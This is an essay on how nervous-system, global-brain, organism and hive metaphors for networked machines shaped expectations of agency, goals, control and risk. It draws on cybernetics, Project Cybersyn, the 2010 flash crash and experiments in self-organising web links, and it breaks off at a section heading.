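# Organism and hive metaphors for networked machines and how they shaped expectations of risk

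## What the comparisons claim and the terms needed to judge them

People have often compared telegraph lines, telephone exchanges and the internet to nerves, brains, organisms and hives, and have based many expectations about what the machines would one day do on those comparisons. The comparisons matter for artificial intelligence because AI systems increasingly run as many connected programs at once. Each comparison also comes with ready answers to some hard questions about whether all those machines amount to one thing with a will, what that thing would want, and whether anybody could stop it.

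In 2008, the technology writer Kevin Kelly published *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, an essay about what he called the One Machine, meaning all the computing devices in the world that are connected online. Kelly used several different comparisons to describe this one network. He gave it a metabolism, measured in watts per kilogram, and likened the rhythm of its daily traffic to a heartbeat. He compared the way it regulates the flow of data to the way a beehive regulates its temperature, since in both cases the members do together what none could do alone. He wrote that its biggest clouds of servers, including Google's and Amazon's, behave together like an animal looking for energy and money. He also thought the One Machine might eventually become conscious, and proposed a search for its mind modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

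Each metaphor describes the same cables and computers but suggests a different danger. If the network is a nervous system, the danger is a seizure, in which one signal disrupts the whole system at once. Kelly reprinted a chart of the October 2008 crash, in which markets around the world fell together as if one organism were responding to a signal. If the network is a brain, it may become conscious. People who think of it as an organism tend to worry that they are cells in a body whose interests differ from theirs. The hive metaphor produces two contradictory fears. One is of an enemy with a single will that controls every machine, and the other is of an enemy with no leader to bargain with or remove.

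The hopes vary in the same way. In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) expected a brain-like Web to find the answer to practically any question that somebody had already answered.

### How a metaphor carries features across

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. Flusberg and Matlock (2026), in *Metaphor*, use the standard terms "target" for the thing described and "source" for the thing that supplies the words. When someone calls the internet a nervous system, the internet is the target and the nervous system is the source. The comparison brings several correspondences with it. If love is a journey, then the lovers are travellers, their problems are obstacles on the road, and a couple who separate are parting ways. Likewise, if cables are nerves, then cameras are eyes, and the comparison implies a body they belong to. The choice of source can matter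 in practice, since metaphors affect how people reason about illness or wildfires.

Some of what a metaphor implies never fits its subject. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson illustrate this with the idea that time is money. English speakers spend, waste, budget and invest time, but no bank will hold it for them, and nobody who gives away an hour can get the same hour back. The parts of a metaphor that do fit can also draw attention away from aspects of the subject that it leaves out. People who think of an argument as a battle attack positions and defend their own, and they may forget that their opponent is giving up time to reach an understanding with them.

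Other features of a comparison carry over unnoticed. Lakoff and Johnson's best example is the ordinary way of talking about communication, in which a speaker puts ideas into words and sends them to a listener, who takes them out again. This seems to imply that the meaning is in the words themselves, a false assumption that is hard to spot because it doesn't look like an assumption. Usually it does no harm. But somebody once asked an overnight guest to "sit in the apple juice seat", a phrase that means nothing unless one can see the breakfast table, with orange juice at three places and apple juice at the fourth.

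*Analogy*, by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), explains how comparing two things leads people to make further inferences. They first line up the relations the two things share. They then project onto the unfamiliar thing whatever is connected to those relations in the familiar one but not yet present in the unfamiliar one. This "candidate inference" may be wrong, so it has to be checked against what is known about the unfamiliar thing. People also prefer to map whole systems of relations, especially causal ones, over isolated relations.

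That preference probably explains much of how people think about networks. Suppose someone reasonably accepts that the internet, like a brain, passes signals between a great many units. In animals, such signalling goes with appetite, fear of injury and other traits that keep them alive. The person then attributes appetite and fear to the internet too, although the observation supported only the signalling.

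The philosopher Mary Hesse developed a useful way to sort the list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains by comparing a gas to a crowd of billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the features that molecules and balls share, such as mass, and the negative analogy consists of those they don't, such as the balls' colours. The neutral analogy consists of the features we don't yet know whether they share, and these suggest new hypotheses.

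A comparison can work in one case and fail in another. Niels Bohr's picture of the atom worked well for hydrogen, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its neutral features turned out to be negative ones when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron.

For a computer network and a brain, the positive analogy includes the many units and the links between them. The negative analogy includes ownership, because different people and firms own the computers and can unplug or replace their own, which nobody can do with a neuron. Whether the whole pursues goals belongs, at the start, to the neutral part, as does nearly everything that makes these comparisons exciting or alarming. The question is worth asking even though it came from a metaphor, but a later event that resembles the metaphor does not necessarily confirm it. The resemblance may be in the signals, when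 the dispute was about goals.

### Metaphor, model and literal claim

The sentence "the network is a brain" can be meant in three quite different ways. One is as a metaphor, which suggests a likeness. Heylighen and Bollen begin with a metaphor when they remark that, if society is an organism, communication channels play the part of nerves. The comparison is helpful, but no measurement could show it to be wrong.

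A model maps one thing onto another precisely enough to yield predictions, and Heylighen and Bollen go on to build one. They start from Hebb's rule, which holds that concepts (or, in the original, nerve cells) that are often active together become more strongly connected. In their equivalent for Web pages, each link grows stronger when users follow it and weaker when they neglect it. If a user moves from page A to page B to page C, the algorithm proposes a direct link from A to C and a return link from B to A, and it shows users only the proposed links that gather enough strength. Pages that people use together should therefore end up close together, even if they began many steps apart. This prediction is useful because it could turn out false. The model does not cover whether the Web would want anything.

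A metaphor needs more than matching numbers to become a model. Kelly noted that living cells at rest use between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram and that efficient servers in 2005 used 11, and he predicted that the whole network would approach the rate of a living organism. But a two-kilogram laptop that draws 20 watts already uses 10 watts per kilogram, and nobody considers it an organism. The comparison does not explain why the figures should match or what else would follow if they did.

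A literal claim states that the thing really is an organism, a brain or a hive. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler made one in 1911 when he told his colleagues that the animal colony is "a true organism" and not merely analogous to one, and offered the ant colony as evidence. Claims about the network rarely go that far, though some come close. The Long Now Foundation's *Technium Unbound*, which presents a 2014 talk by Kelly, describes phones, chips, cables and six billion human minds as a planetary superorganism and adds that this is "more than just a metaphor". (A superorganism is a living system whose parts are themselves organisms.) Testing such a claim requires a definition of "organism", and the answer may depend heavily on which definition one picks.

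Writers move between these strengths of claim, often within a page. In *The Global Superorganism*, Francis Heylighen says he is mainly asking how far it is useful to model human society as if it were a superorganism, rather than whether it is one in the strict sense. He calls this approach the "collective stance", a phrase borrowed from another researcher. Yet in his abstract he argues that society produces its own components and can "therefore" be seen as a living system, which is nearer to the literal claim.

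Kelly complained that earlier talk of a global superorganism had been "lyrical metaphor" at best, and he laid out four claims of increasing strength: that the superorganism is manufactured, that it is autonomous, that it is autonomous and smart, and that it is autonomous and conscious. He thought very few people would deny the weakest claim or affirm the strongest. His hunch was that the network had passed the second stage and was entering the third. The ranking is helpful as long as readers remember that evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next.

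### Agents, goals and two kinds of control

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting on the dial, and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. This is feedback control, in which a system measures its deviation from a target and acts to reduce it. Saying that the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees is harmless, but it adds nothing to the explanation of how the thermostat works.

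An agent is a system whose behaviour is best explained by goals it pursues using information about its surroundings. A goal is an outcome that a system keeps working towards, changing its methods when circumstances change. A dog shut out of the kitchen tries the back door, then the window, then whines at its owner, and its goal of getting dinner explains all three actions. A thermostat whose boiler has broken keeps closing the same switch. There is no sharp line between the two cases, and plenty of software falls in between.

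A market is an example of distributed control, which is feedback control that many parts carry out together with no central controller. Nobody sets the world price of onions. When a harvest fails, the price rises, shoppers buy fewer onions, growers elsewhere send more, and the shortage shrinks. Heylighen treats the market as a control system of this sort for society as a whole. Every trader has goals, but it does not follow that the market has any, because the correction results from what traders do for their own reasons, and for most purposes that explanation is enough.

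A committee is a harder case. Three people must hire someone. Each has a different favourite, so they settle on a fourth candidate whom all of them ranked second. The committee then writes the offer, negotiates the salary and defends the choice to management, even though the candidate was nobody's first choice. A group that itself meets the conditions for being an agent is a collective agent, and its goals need not match those of any member. Philosophers have had to work to state those conditions formally.

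Emergence is a much weaker idea than agency. A whole has emergent behaviour when it behaves in ways that are not evident from its parts taken singly. A traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. This backward movement is emergent, but the jam has no goal. Kelly defines his superorganism partly by its "emergent behaviors", and a reader can accept that it has all of them without accepting that it has a mind.

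The word "control" can mean feedback control or human control. Human control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop a system. A system can have excellent feedback control and no human control, like a car whose cruise control holds it at 110 kilometres an hour and ignores the brake pedal. Feedback can even work against the people in charge. If someone opens a window to cool a room, the thermostat will make the heating burn more gas. Similarly, a network that routes traffic around failed machines will also route around a machine that somebody unplugged on purpose.

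Heylighen's statement in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* that "no individual, organization or machine is in control" of the worldwide network needs careful reading. It may mean that the network lacks a central regulator, which is also true of many ordinary markets. It may also mean that people could not stop the network if they tried, which would need separate evidence.

### The four comparisons side by side

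The entries below record what each picture invites people to assume, whether or not the assumption is true.

| Comparison | What is compared with what | Agency | Goals | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous system | Cables and channels with nerves; institutions and machines with organs and muscles | Belongs to the body that the nerves serve | Those of that body, such as a nation or humanity | Orders from a centre, or reflexes |
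| Brain | Computers, people and their links with neurons and synapses | One thinker, perhaps not yet awake | Its own, and possibly unlike ours | The brain directs; people are inside it |
| Organism | People, firms and machines with cells and organs | One living whole | Survival and growth of the whole | Spread through the body; cells cannot opt out |
| Hive, as one will | Machines with bees that share a mind | One agent with many bodies | The same for every member | Whoever or whatever holds the will |
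| Hive, with nobody in charge | Machines with bees that follow simple rules | Perhaps none above the single bee | None that anyone chose for the group | No leader to persuade or remove |

The hive has two rows because people use the phrase "hive mind" in both senses, sometimes without saying which. None of the rows leaves much room for conflict among the parts. Heylighen, though sympathetic to these ideas, considers the neglect of conflict and competition a major shortcoming of treating society as an organism.

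### Three questions about any network

One can judge whether a comparison helps by asking the same three questions about the machines it describes. Do they form one agent? If so, does that agent have its makers' goals, its users' goals, or goals that neither group holds? And who could direct, correct or stop it?

Heylighen and Bollen were hopeful that a worldwide network could pool what people know, because knowledge loses little by being shared. They were much less sure that it could merge what people want into one "global good", and thought this impossible to predict. They also wondered whether individuals would agree to join a system they only partially controlled.

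The questions can also reverse the lesson of an example. When Kelly looked for signs that the internet was starting to govern itself, one of the first he cited was the botnet, a hidden network of computers, sometimes a million of them, that floods a chosen target with requests until it goes offline. Kelly himself says that a master computer commands these machines, so its operator sets the goal and has the control. To the target, the botnet looks like a hive in both senses, since the machines act with a single purpose and it is very hard to find who commands them. But the owners of the computers have lost some control over them to the person running the botnet.

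## The network as a nervous system

In 1860 *The Social Organism*, an essay by the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, called the likeness between telegraph wires and nerves "familiar to all" and argued that it went further than people supposed. In a vertebrate the great nerves run beside the great arteries, and in Britain the telegraph ran beside the railways. A branch of the sympathetic nerve follows each artery and controls its width, so that blood flows where the body needs it. Similarly, one telegraph wire along each railway was used to regulate traffic, delaying or speeding up trains as local conditions required. Spencer expected more parallels to appear once the telegraph had fully developed, but he did not say which.

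Spencer's comparison of wires to nerves was a detail in a larger argument. He held that societies, like animals, grow in size and complexity, that their parts come to depend on one another, and that the whole outlives its members. He compared Parliament to the higher brain, whose job was to average the interests of the different classes, much as a good brain balances its owner's desires. He also compared emergency government to a reflex. A man who hears a loud noise jumps before he thinks, then decides whether the jump was sensible. Similarly, in a national emergency the king and his ministers gave orders without waiting for Parliament, which later debated whether to excuse them.

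The difference Spencer thought perhaps the most important was that only one special tissue feels in an animal, so the other parts rightly serve it, whereas every member of a society feels and the community as a whole "has no corporate consciousness". He concluded that nobody may sacrifice citizens to a supposed benefit of the State, which exists only for their sake. He weakened the point by adding that labouring people felt less than educated ones. Spencer titled a chapter of his later *Principles of Sociology* "A Society Is an Organism", but he kept the reservation. In a passage Heylighen quotes from the book, he describes the consciousness of a society as "diffused throughout the aggregate", with no organ that feels for the whole.

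Spencer based his view of whose goals should count on a point where the comparison between society and a body fails. His friend, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, followed the comparison through and reached the opposite political conclusion. In an 1871 lecture, *Administrative Nihilism*, Huxley argued that if society really resembled a body, it would need more government, because a body could not last long if every muscle denied the nervous system's right to interfere with it.

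### Messages and feedback

Spencer compared the layout and growth of the two systems, while the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, compared how they worked. During the Second World War, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow had studied how to predict an aircraft's path so that gunners could aim ahead of it. The problem involved a gunner and a pilot as well as their machines, so Wiener and Bigelow needed the same mathematics for people and machines. They came to think that control and communication were inseparable, and that the message was what mattered in both, whether wires, levers or nerves carried it.

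Controlling something requires messages to come back as well as go out. A railway signalman who pulls a lever cannot assume that the signal has moved, since snow may have bent the arm, so a device in his tower shows him its actual position. In Wiener's account, picking up a pencil works the same way. Signals from the eyes and joints show how far the hand still has to go, and the movement reduces that distance at every stage, without the person deciding which muscles to contract.

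Engineers already knew that a feedback loop can fail by overcorrecting. If a ship's steering engine corrects too sharply, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further the other way, and the mechanism breaks down in what Wiener calls "a wild oscillation". He and Bigelow reasoned that if voluntary movement depends on feedback, it should fail the same way in some patients. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether there was an illness in which someone reaching for a pencil overshoots and swings uncontrollably back and forth. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was. The condition, known as purpose tremor, is often associated with injury to the cerebellum. A patient who has it will swing a glass of water until it is empty before it reaches his mouth.

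The analogy succeeded as a model because it yielded a prediction. Wiener and Bigelow worked out from the engineering what to look for in the clinic, and the prediction could have been wrong. The success was modest, though, since Rosenblueth already knew of the disease and other mechanisms can make a hand shake.

In a simple model of the tremor, a system corrects a fraction *k* of its distance from the target at each step, so each error is (1 − *k*) times the last.

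| *k* | Successive errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Settles without overshooting |
| 1.8 | 10, −8, 6.4, −5.12 | Overshoots every time, but settles |
| 2.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 | Each swing is bigger than the last |

Any *k* between 0 and 2 eventually removes the error, and at exactly 2 the system swings between 10 and −10 forever. Above 2, each correction leaves a larger error than the one it was meant to remove. The target is the same in every row of the table, and every part of the system may be working perfectly.

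Correcting on late information has much the same effect as correcting too strongly. With *k* at 1.2 and an up-to-date reading, the errors run 10, −2, 0.4, and are nearly gone. If the system instead acts on a reading one step old, and the reading before the first was also 10, the errors run 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, and the swings keep growing. A shower whose hot water takes ten seconds to arrive is hard to adjust for the same reason. Wiener gives the related result that a device whose output is its input after a delay becomes unstable once the feedback returns more than the whole of the output.

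This is why cyberneticians feared overcorrection and oscillation more than malice. The equation has no term for ill will. A system with a sensible target and conscientious operators can still wreck itself, and the operators make it worse if they respond by trying harder. Symbolic AI, the research on reasoning by explicit rules that began in the 1950s, started from a different picture of the brain. *The Birth of Cybernetics* contrasts that thinking brain with the cybernetic one, which engages with the world through feedback loops.

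In a 1960 essay in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener also warned that people who start a machine too fast for them to interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He drew on fairy tales such as the sorcerer's apprentice. The warning does not follow from the theory of feedback, in which *k* measures how hard a system pushes towards its target, whatever the target is.

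### A loop with no controller

A market, such as the one for onions, corrects its shortages without anyone in charge. Heylighen describes it as a feedback loop, using William Powers's theory of control in living organisms. The goal is for supply to match demand, the price registers the error, and production corrects it. Demand and supply combine the wants of all the consumers and the actions of all the producers.

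Heylighen contrasts this with the Soviet economy, where planners had to calculate how many shoes a population needed and then sent down orders with little regard for their effects. Following the cybernetician and Soviet dissident Valentin Turchin, he says the system lacked feedback. The contrast is a good one, but a system with feedback can still have too much or too little. Heylighen considers it a strength of markets that small changes in price cause large changes in production, which means a high *k* in the arithmetic above. Strong responses can cause problems in pig farming, where farmers respond to today's price with pigs that reach the market a year or more later. They tend to produce a glut and then a shortage, a pattern economists have studied since the 1920s as the hog cycle.

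Heylighen argues that the loop's goal comes from consumers, whose demand reflects their higher values, such as survival and quality of life. That is only partly right, because prices reflect only the wants that people have money to act on. A hungry family with no money adds nothing to the demand for bread, so its hunger doesn't count as a shortage in the loop. The target is therefore a sum of desires weighted by wealth, which nobody chose as a goal for society. Producers can also change the target directly. A firm with too many shoes can cut production, or it can advertise until people want more shoes.

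Some harms never enter the loop. A tannery saves money by emptying its waste into a river, but the harm to people downstream is not included in the price of leather. The market therefore receives no error signal and makes no correction. In a bubble, the loop responds in the wrong direction. A rising price attracts buyers who expect it to rise further, so demand grows when it should shrink. This amounts to a negative *k*. At *k* = −0.5, an error of 10 becomes 15, then 22.5, and keeps growing without swinging back.

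Heylighen concedes both failures. He argues that replacing some producers or consumers would not cure them, because the market reacts as a whole. Instead, a government has to impose taxes, regulations or subsidies from outside. He adds that voters can remove a government that does this badly, whereas nobody can replace the global market. The loop with no controller therefore needs human control, which people have to exercise by some means other than buying and selling.

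### Putting the comparison to work

The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan applied the comparison to electric communication in general. In *Understanding Media* (1964) he wrote that "we have extended our central nervous system itself in a global embrace". He meant that the telegraph, radio and television extended the nerves as the wheel had extended the foot. He expected people to become numb to protect themselves from feeling every disaster on earth. He also saw a danger in private interests "taking a lease on our eyes and ears and nerves". McLuhan's version of the metaphor leaves room to ask who is in charge, because he begins with the nerves of individual people, which ought to serve the person they belong to. That question is harder to ask when the nerves belong to a whole society or company.

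Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, used the nervous system as a plan for organisations. His *Brain of the Firm* (1972) sets out the "viable system model", in which an organisation needs five functions to survive, each with a counterpart in the human body. The operating units do the work, like muscles and organs. A second function damps oscillations between them, as when two workshops keep over-ordering in response to each other. Above these, a third manages the present, a fourth watches the outside world and the future, and a fifth decides policy. Each operating unit contains the same five functions and runs its own affairs. When a unit has a problem it cannot fix, a signal modelled on pain goes straight up past the usual levels.

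In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile invited Beer to apply these ideas to the industries it was nationalising, which led to Project Cybersyn. Telex machines linked factories to Santiago, where a computer program checked figures such as output and absenteeism for unusual changes. The program warned the factory's managers first, and alerted the next level up only if they did not resolve the problem within a set time. Beer expected delay and overload to be the main dangers. Official statistics were many months out of date, and a minister who tried to take every decision would be overwhelmed.

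The telex network proved the most useful part of the project. When truck owners struck against the government in October 1972, officials used it to locate supplies and working trucks and route them around the blockages, as the historian Eden Medina recounts in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). Beer's design could detect problems such as a cement shortage, but it offered no protection against the military coup of 11 September 1973, which ended the project.

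By his own account, Beer was drawing his model for Allende, and when he reached the top box, for policy, the president said that this was the people. Beer also planned meters that would let citizens signal how content they were while watching a political broadcast. Critics in the British press replied that the same network would suit a government that wanted to watch and command its workers. Both sides had a point, since the diagram is the same whoever occupies the top box.

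Bill Gates of Microsoft applied a tamer version of the idea to business in *Business @ the Speed of Thought* (1999). He urged companies to build a "digital nervous system" that would bring employees the information they needed and keep the rest out of their way. He worried most about slowness, and devoted a chapter to the need for bad news to travel fast. He had little reason to ask whose goals the system would serve, because a company's owners and managers already set them. The employees and customers whose behaviour supplies the information may not share those goals.

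Two years later Paul Horn, the head of research at IBM, proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. He worried that computer systems were becoming so complex that there would soon not be enough skilled people to run them, so the systems would have to configure, repair and protect themselves. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), by Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, also of IBM, warned that people would still set the goals, and that the machines would make human errors rarer but greatly magnify the consequences of any error in a goal. The comparison with the body doesn't help with this problem, because the nervous system regulates blood pressure without anyone having to choose a target.

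### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated the causes, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* presented the final findings on 30 September. Markets had been uneasy all day. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Bart Chilton (2010) blamed the unease largely on worsening economic news from Europe and said that there was "no one culprit".

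*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account, in which a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts at 2:32 p.m. to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion. The group used a program that aimed to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

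The program was a feedback device that measured the wrong thing. Its designers used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell about 1,800 in the next. If 40,000 did, it would try to sell 3,600, even if nobody wanted to keep the extra contracts. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, pushed up the volume by passing contracts back and forth. According to the regulators' report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

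The program sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* puts the drop in the index at about 3% in four minutes. By 2:45:28 there were buy orders left for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. The disruption was worse in individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back near where they had been.

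Feedback theory explains this better than the idea that the machines panicked. Kirilenko and colleagues examined E-mini transactions on that Thursday and the three days before it, and found that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. On all four days they tended to buy in the seconds when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. Together with the slower intermediaries, they never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The same trading pattern had done no visible harm on Wednesday, when there was much less selling to absorb.

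The details of the crash fit only part of what Wiener described. His tremor patient swings past the glass in both directions, whereas the E-mini kept falling until the exchange paused trading. That is the runaway pattern of a negative *k*, and a brief pause is a sensible remedy because it gives buyers time to return. The explanation also doesn't depend on nerves, since an engineer could reach it from steering gear and steam valves alone. One crash is weak evidence, because similar programs ran on thousands of days without one.

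The crash also involved some malice, which the official report had missed and which an observer looking only for instability would not have looked for. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, on the day of the crash and on other days. He pleaded guilty the following year. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

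People had set every target in the episode. The fund chose the 9% figure and decided to ignore the price. The exchange had decided how large a price jump would trigger its pause. Afterwards, as PLANSPONSOR reports, the exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, and they and the regulators agreed on a trial rule that halted any S&P 500 share for five minutes if it moved 10% within five. The exchanges set the threshold for cancelling at 60%, so an investor whose shares had sold for 59% less than at 2:40 lost the money. Thinking of the market as a nervous system helps to explain why a five-second pause could stop the fall, but it does not help to decide who should bear the losses.

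## The network as a global brain

People who call the network a global brain place the thinking in the network itself, whereas those who call it a nervous system can still leave the thinking to a minister or a company board. In the global brain view, people, computers and the links between them store what humanity knows, connect related pieces of it, learn from experience and make decisions. In *Towards a Global Brain*, Heylighen (1997) compared society with a brain function by function. Reporters and researchers serve as sense organs, libraries and schools as memory, and scientific discovery as the strengthening of synapses. He assigned the higher brain's job, comparing the situation with what the body wants and picking an action, to "government, market, voters".

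These claims describe functions, and all of them could be true of a network that feels nothing, just as a public library stores information without experiencing it. Some writers, such as the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, also hoped for a shared consciousness, but a Web that answers questions well is not evidence of one.

### Plans for a shared memory

Paul Otlet, a Belgian lawyer, began building the global brain's memory on index cards. In 1895 he and his colleague Henri La Fontaine set up an office in Brussels to compile an international bibliography, which held 15,646,346 cards by April 1934, according to *Visions of Xanadu* (Rayward, 1994). They filed the cards under number codes that grew longer as the subject narrowed. Science was 5, physics 53 and electricity 537, so works on electricity from any country ended up together. Otlet also wanted to take books apart and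 put each fact or passage on its own card or sheet, so that clerks could file it beside related passages from other books.

Answering an inquiry was laborious because the staff had to pull out the cards, copy them by hand and put them back. In 1934 Otlet imagined a desk with no books on it, only a screen and a telephone that connected the reader to documents kept elsewhere. Wright recounts in *Cataloging the World* that the Nazis removed Otlet's collection in 1940.

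In *World Brain*, the English novelist H. G. Wells (1938) complained that experts knew a great deal but that little of it reached the people who governed. When President Roosevelt turned to America's universities for guidance in the Depression, he found plenty of learned men but no common body of advice. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, which he called a "cerebrum for humanity". Its editors would collect, compare, summarise and constantly revise what specialists everywhere were finding out, and microfilm copies on several continents would protect it from war.

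Wells thought about ownership more than many later enthusiasts did. He expected the encyclopaedia to become "a world monopoly" with large revenues. He warned that publishers, cults and propagandists would try to capture or buy it, and that its founders might come to treat it as their property. His remedy was mostly vigilance. He also wrote that the organisation could spread around the world as "a system of mental control", "directing without tyranny", though readers may find this less reassuring than he intended.

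In both plans the store itself was passive, and Otlet's clerks or Wells's editors decided what belonged with what.

### Turchin's levels of control

Valentin Turchin, the cybernetician who criticised Soviet planning, offered a theory of how a store of knowledge could gain new abilities. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) he described the "metasystem transition", in which several systems come under a new level of control and the whole gains an ability that none of them had. Single cells joining to form an animal are one example, and the development of the nervous system is a series of others. An animal with simple reflexes has a fixed path from each sensation to each movement. At the next level, a fixed program connects the reflexes. Then the connections become adjustable, and the animal can learn. After that it can think, which means combining ideas that it has never met together.

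Turchin expected people to combine next, into a "superbeing" whose members would communicate by linking their nervous systems directly. In 1989 he and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn started the Principia Cybernetica Project, which resembled Wells's encyclopaedia on a small scale. Heylighen joined a year later. The members used the internet to write a philosophy of evolution together, and by 1997 they had about 1,200 linked pages.

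Heylighen and Bollen used Turchin's series of control levels to assess the Web of 1996. They placed it just short of learning, because its links stayed as authors had made them. A program that adjusted the links according to use would add a new level of control above them. Turchin's "control" means feedback control, so a network can move up his levels whether human control over it grows, shrinks or stays the same.

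### A web that rearranges itself

In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) describe a program they built to adjust the links between pages as people used them, which they tested on volunteers. They took the 150 most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts and gave each noun a page. The links between pages began with small random strengths. Each page showed its ten strongest links, and visitors clicked on the word they associated most closely with the page's noun. After each click, the program adjusted the strengths and re-sorted the list.

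The rules that Heylighen and Bollen proposed for the Web were given numerical weights. When a visitor goes from A to B to C, each link followed gains 1 (frequency), the direct link from A to C gains 0.5 (transitivity), and each return link gains 0.3 (symmetry).

Suppose page A is about sore throats, B about tonsillitis and C about antibiotics, and several readers go from A to B to C.

| Link | Rule | Gain from one reader | Gain from three readers |
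|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Frequency | 1 | 3 |
| B to C | Frequency | 1 | 3 |
| A to C | Transitivity | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B to A | Symmetry | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C to B | Symmetry | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the weakest link shown on page A, about sore throats, has a strength of 1.2, the third reader raises the link to antibiotics above it. The page now shows a shortcut that its author never made, and each reader who clicks on it adds a full point to its strength. If nobody clicks on it, the shortcut keeps its strength, but other links overtake it and it drops off the list. Readers who take the shortcut and go on to a page D start to build a link from A to D, so a long path can shrink to a single step.

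Symmetry and transitivity can also connect two pages whose readers go on to the same third page. If readers of a hay fever page and readers of an asthma page both go on to a page about pollen, symmetry builds a link back from pollen to asthma. A reader who then goes from hay fever to pollen to asthma strengthens a direct link from hay fever to asthma.

Bollen and Heylighen ran the experiment twice, with more than 600 volunteers each time, and used the symmetry rule only in the second run. The word "mind" began with a random list of words that included "table", "party" and "wife". After 4,200 clicks across the whole network, its list started with "thought", "idea", "knowledge" and "view". In the second run, the 150 nouns settled into nine groups that mostly made sense, such as words for time and words for authority. At least six of the 20 strongest links had gained strength through transitivity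 and symmetry before visitors began choosing them directly.

Heylighen also had the finished network play a television word game in which a player guesses a word from clues. The program activated the clue words, passed the activation along their links in proportion to each link's strength, and answered with the word that received the most activation. For "society" and "control", it could answer "government". Heylighen judged that it played about as well as a person within its 150-word vocabulary.

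The experiments are good evidence that simple local rules can gather associations that people already share. The two runs ended with groups that overlapped by 76%, although Bollen and Heylighen did not consider two runs conclusive. The experiments are weaker evidence about the Web at large, because every visitor had the same task and nobody stood to gain from a false association. On the real Web, a pharmacy might pay people to click from a page on sore throats to one on its own brand of lozenges. Bollen and Heylighen suggested rewarding a link only if the reader stayed on the page for a while, but people paid to click could also stay on the page.

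The experiments also had a milder problem that arose without any cheating. Words with many incoming links attracted more visitors, whose clicks strengthened those links. In the first run, almost every path ended in one cluster of related words, and words outside it had little chance to gain good links. Symmetry eased this "attractor effect" by building links that led back out of the cluster.

### PageRank

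PageRank, the method that Google's founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page published in 1998, also pools many people's judgement, but it uses the links authors put on their pages instead of the paths readers take. A page scores well if high-scoring pages link to it. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and each page's new score is 0.15 plus 0.85 times the total it receives. A computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

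Suppose A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The scores settle at about 1.16 for A, 0.64 for B and 1.19 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores higher because C's high score counts only toward A, while A's score is split between B and C.

PageRank sorts pages without changing the links between them, so in Turchin's terms it doesn't make the Web learn. Brin and Page took the idea from academic citations, where a paper matters more if important papers cite it, and not from the brain. A machine can therefore use what millions of people know even if no one treats the network as a brain. The comparison was still useful because it led Heylighen and Bollen to learning from use, which search companies also came to rely on. In 2023 Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, testified in court that the company used records of people's clicks to rank results.

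### Goertzel's digital mind

In 1996 the American mathematician Ben Goertzel proposed a "WorldWideBrain", an intelligence that would arise from a community of smart programs spread across the Web. Heylighen complained in Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* that none of the proposals he had read made clear how such a network would learn or solve problems. The two men nonetheless founded the Global Brain Group, a discussion group that most of the active researchers joined.

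Goertzel then tried to build the missing mechanism. He co-founded a company in New York, later called Webmind, to write a system made of many smaller programs that would reason, handle language or look for patterns in data. They would all work on a shared web of linked concepts that could spread over many computers. The company ran out of money and closed in 2001, after the dot-com crash, without producing a general intelligence. Its closure doesn't settle whether the design could have worked, though several years of work had given it some chance to show results.

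The two projects differ most in whether they could run without people. Heylighen's global brain depends on its users' choices, and he expected it to stop if they all left. Goertzel's programs were supposed to think for themselves, so they could in principle carry on. That makes his version a much better candidate for an agent and raises the question of what goals the programs would have.

### The Global Brain Institute

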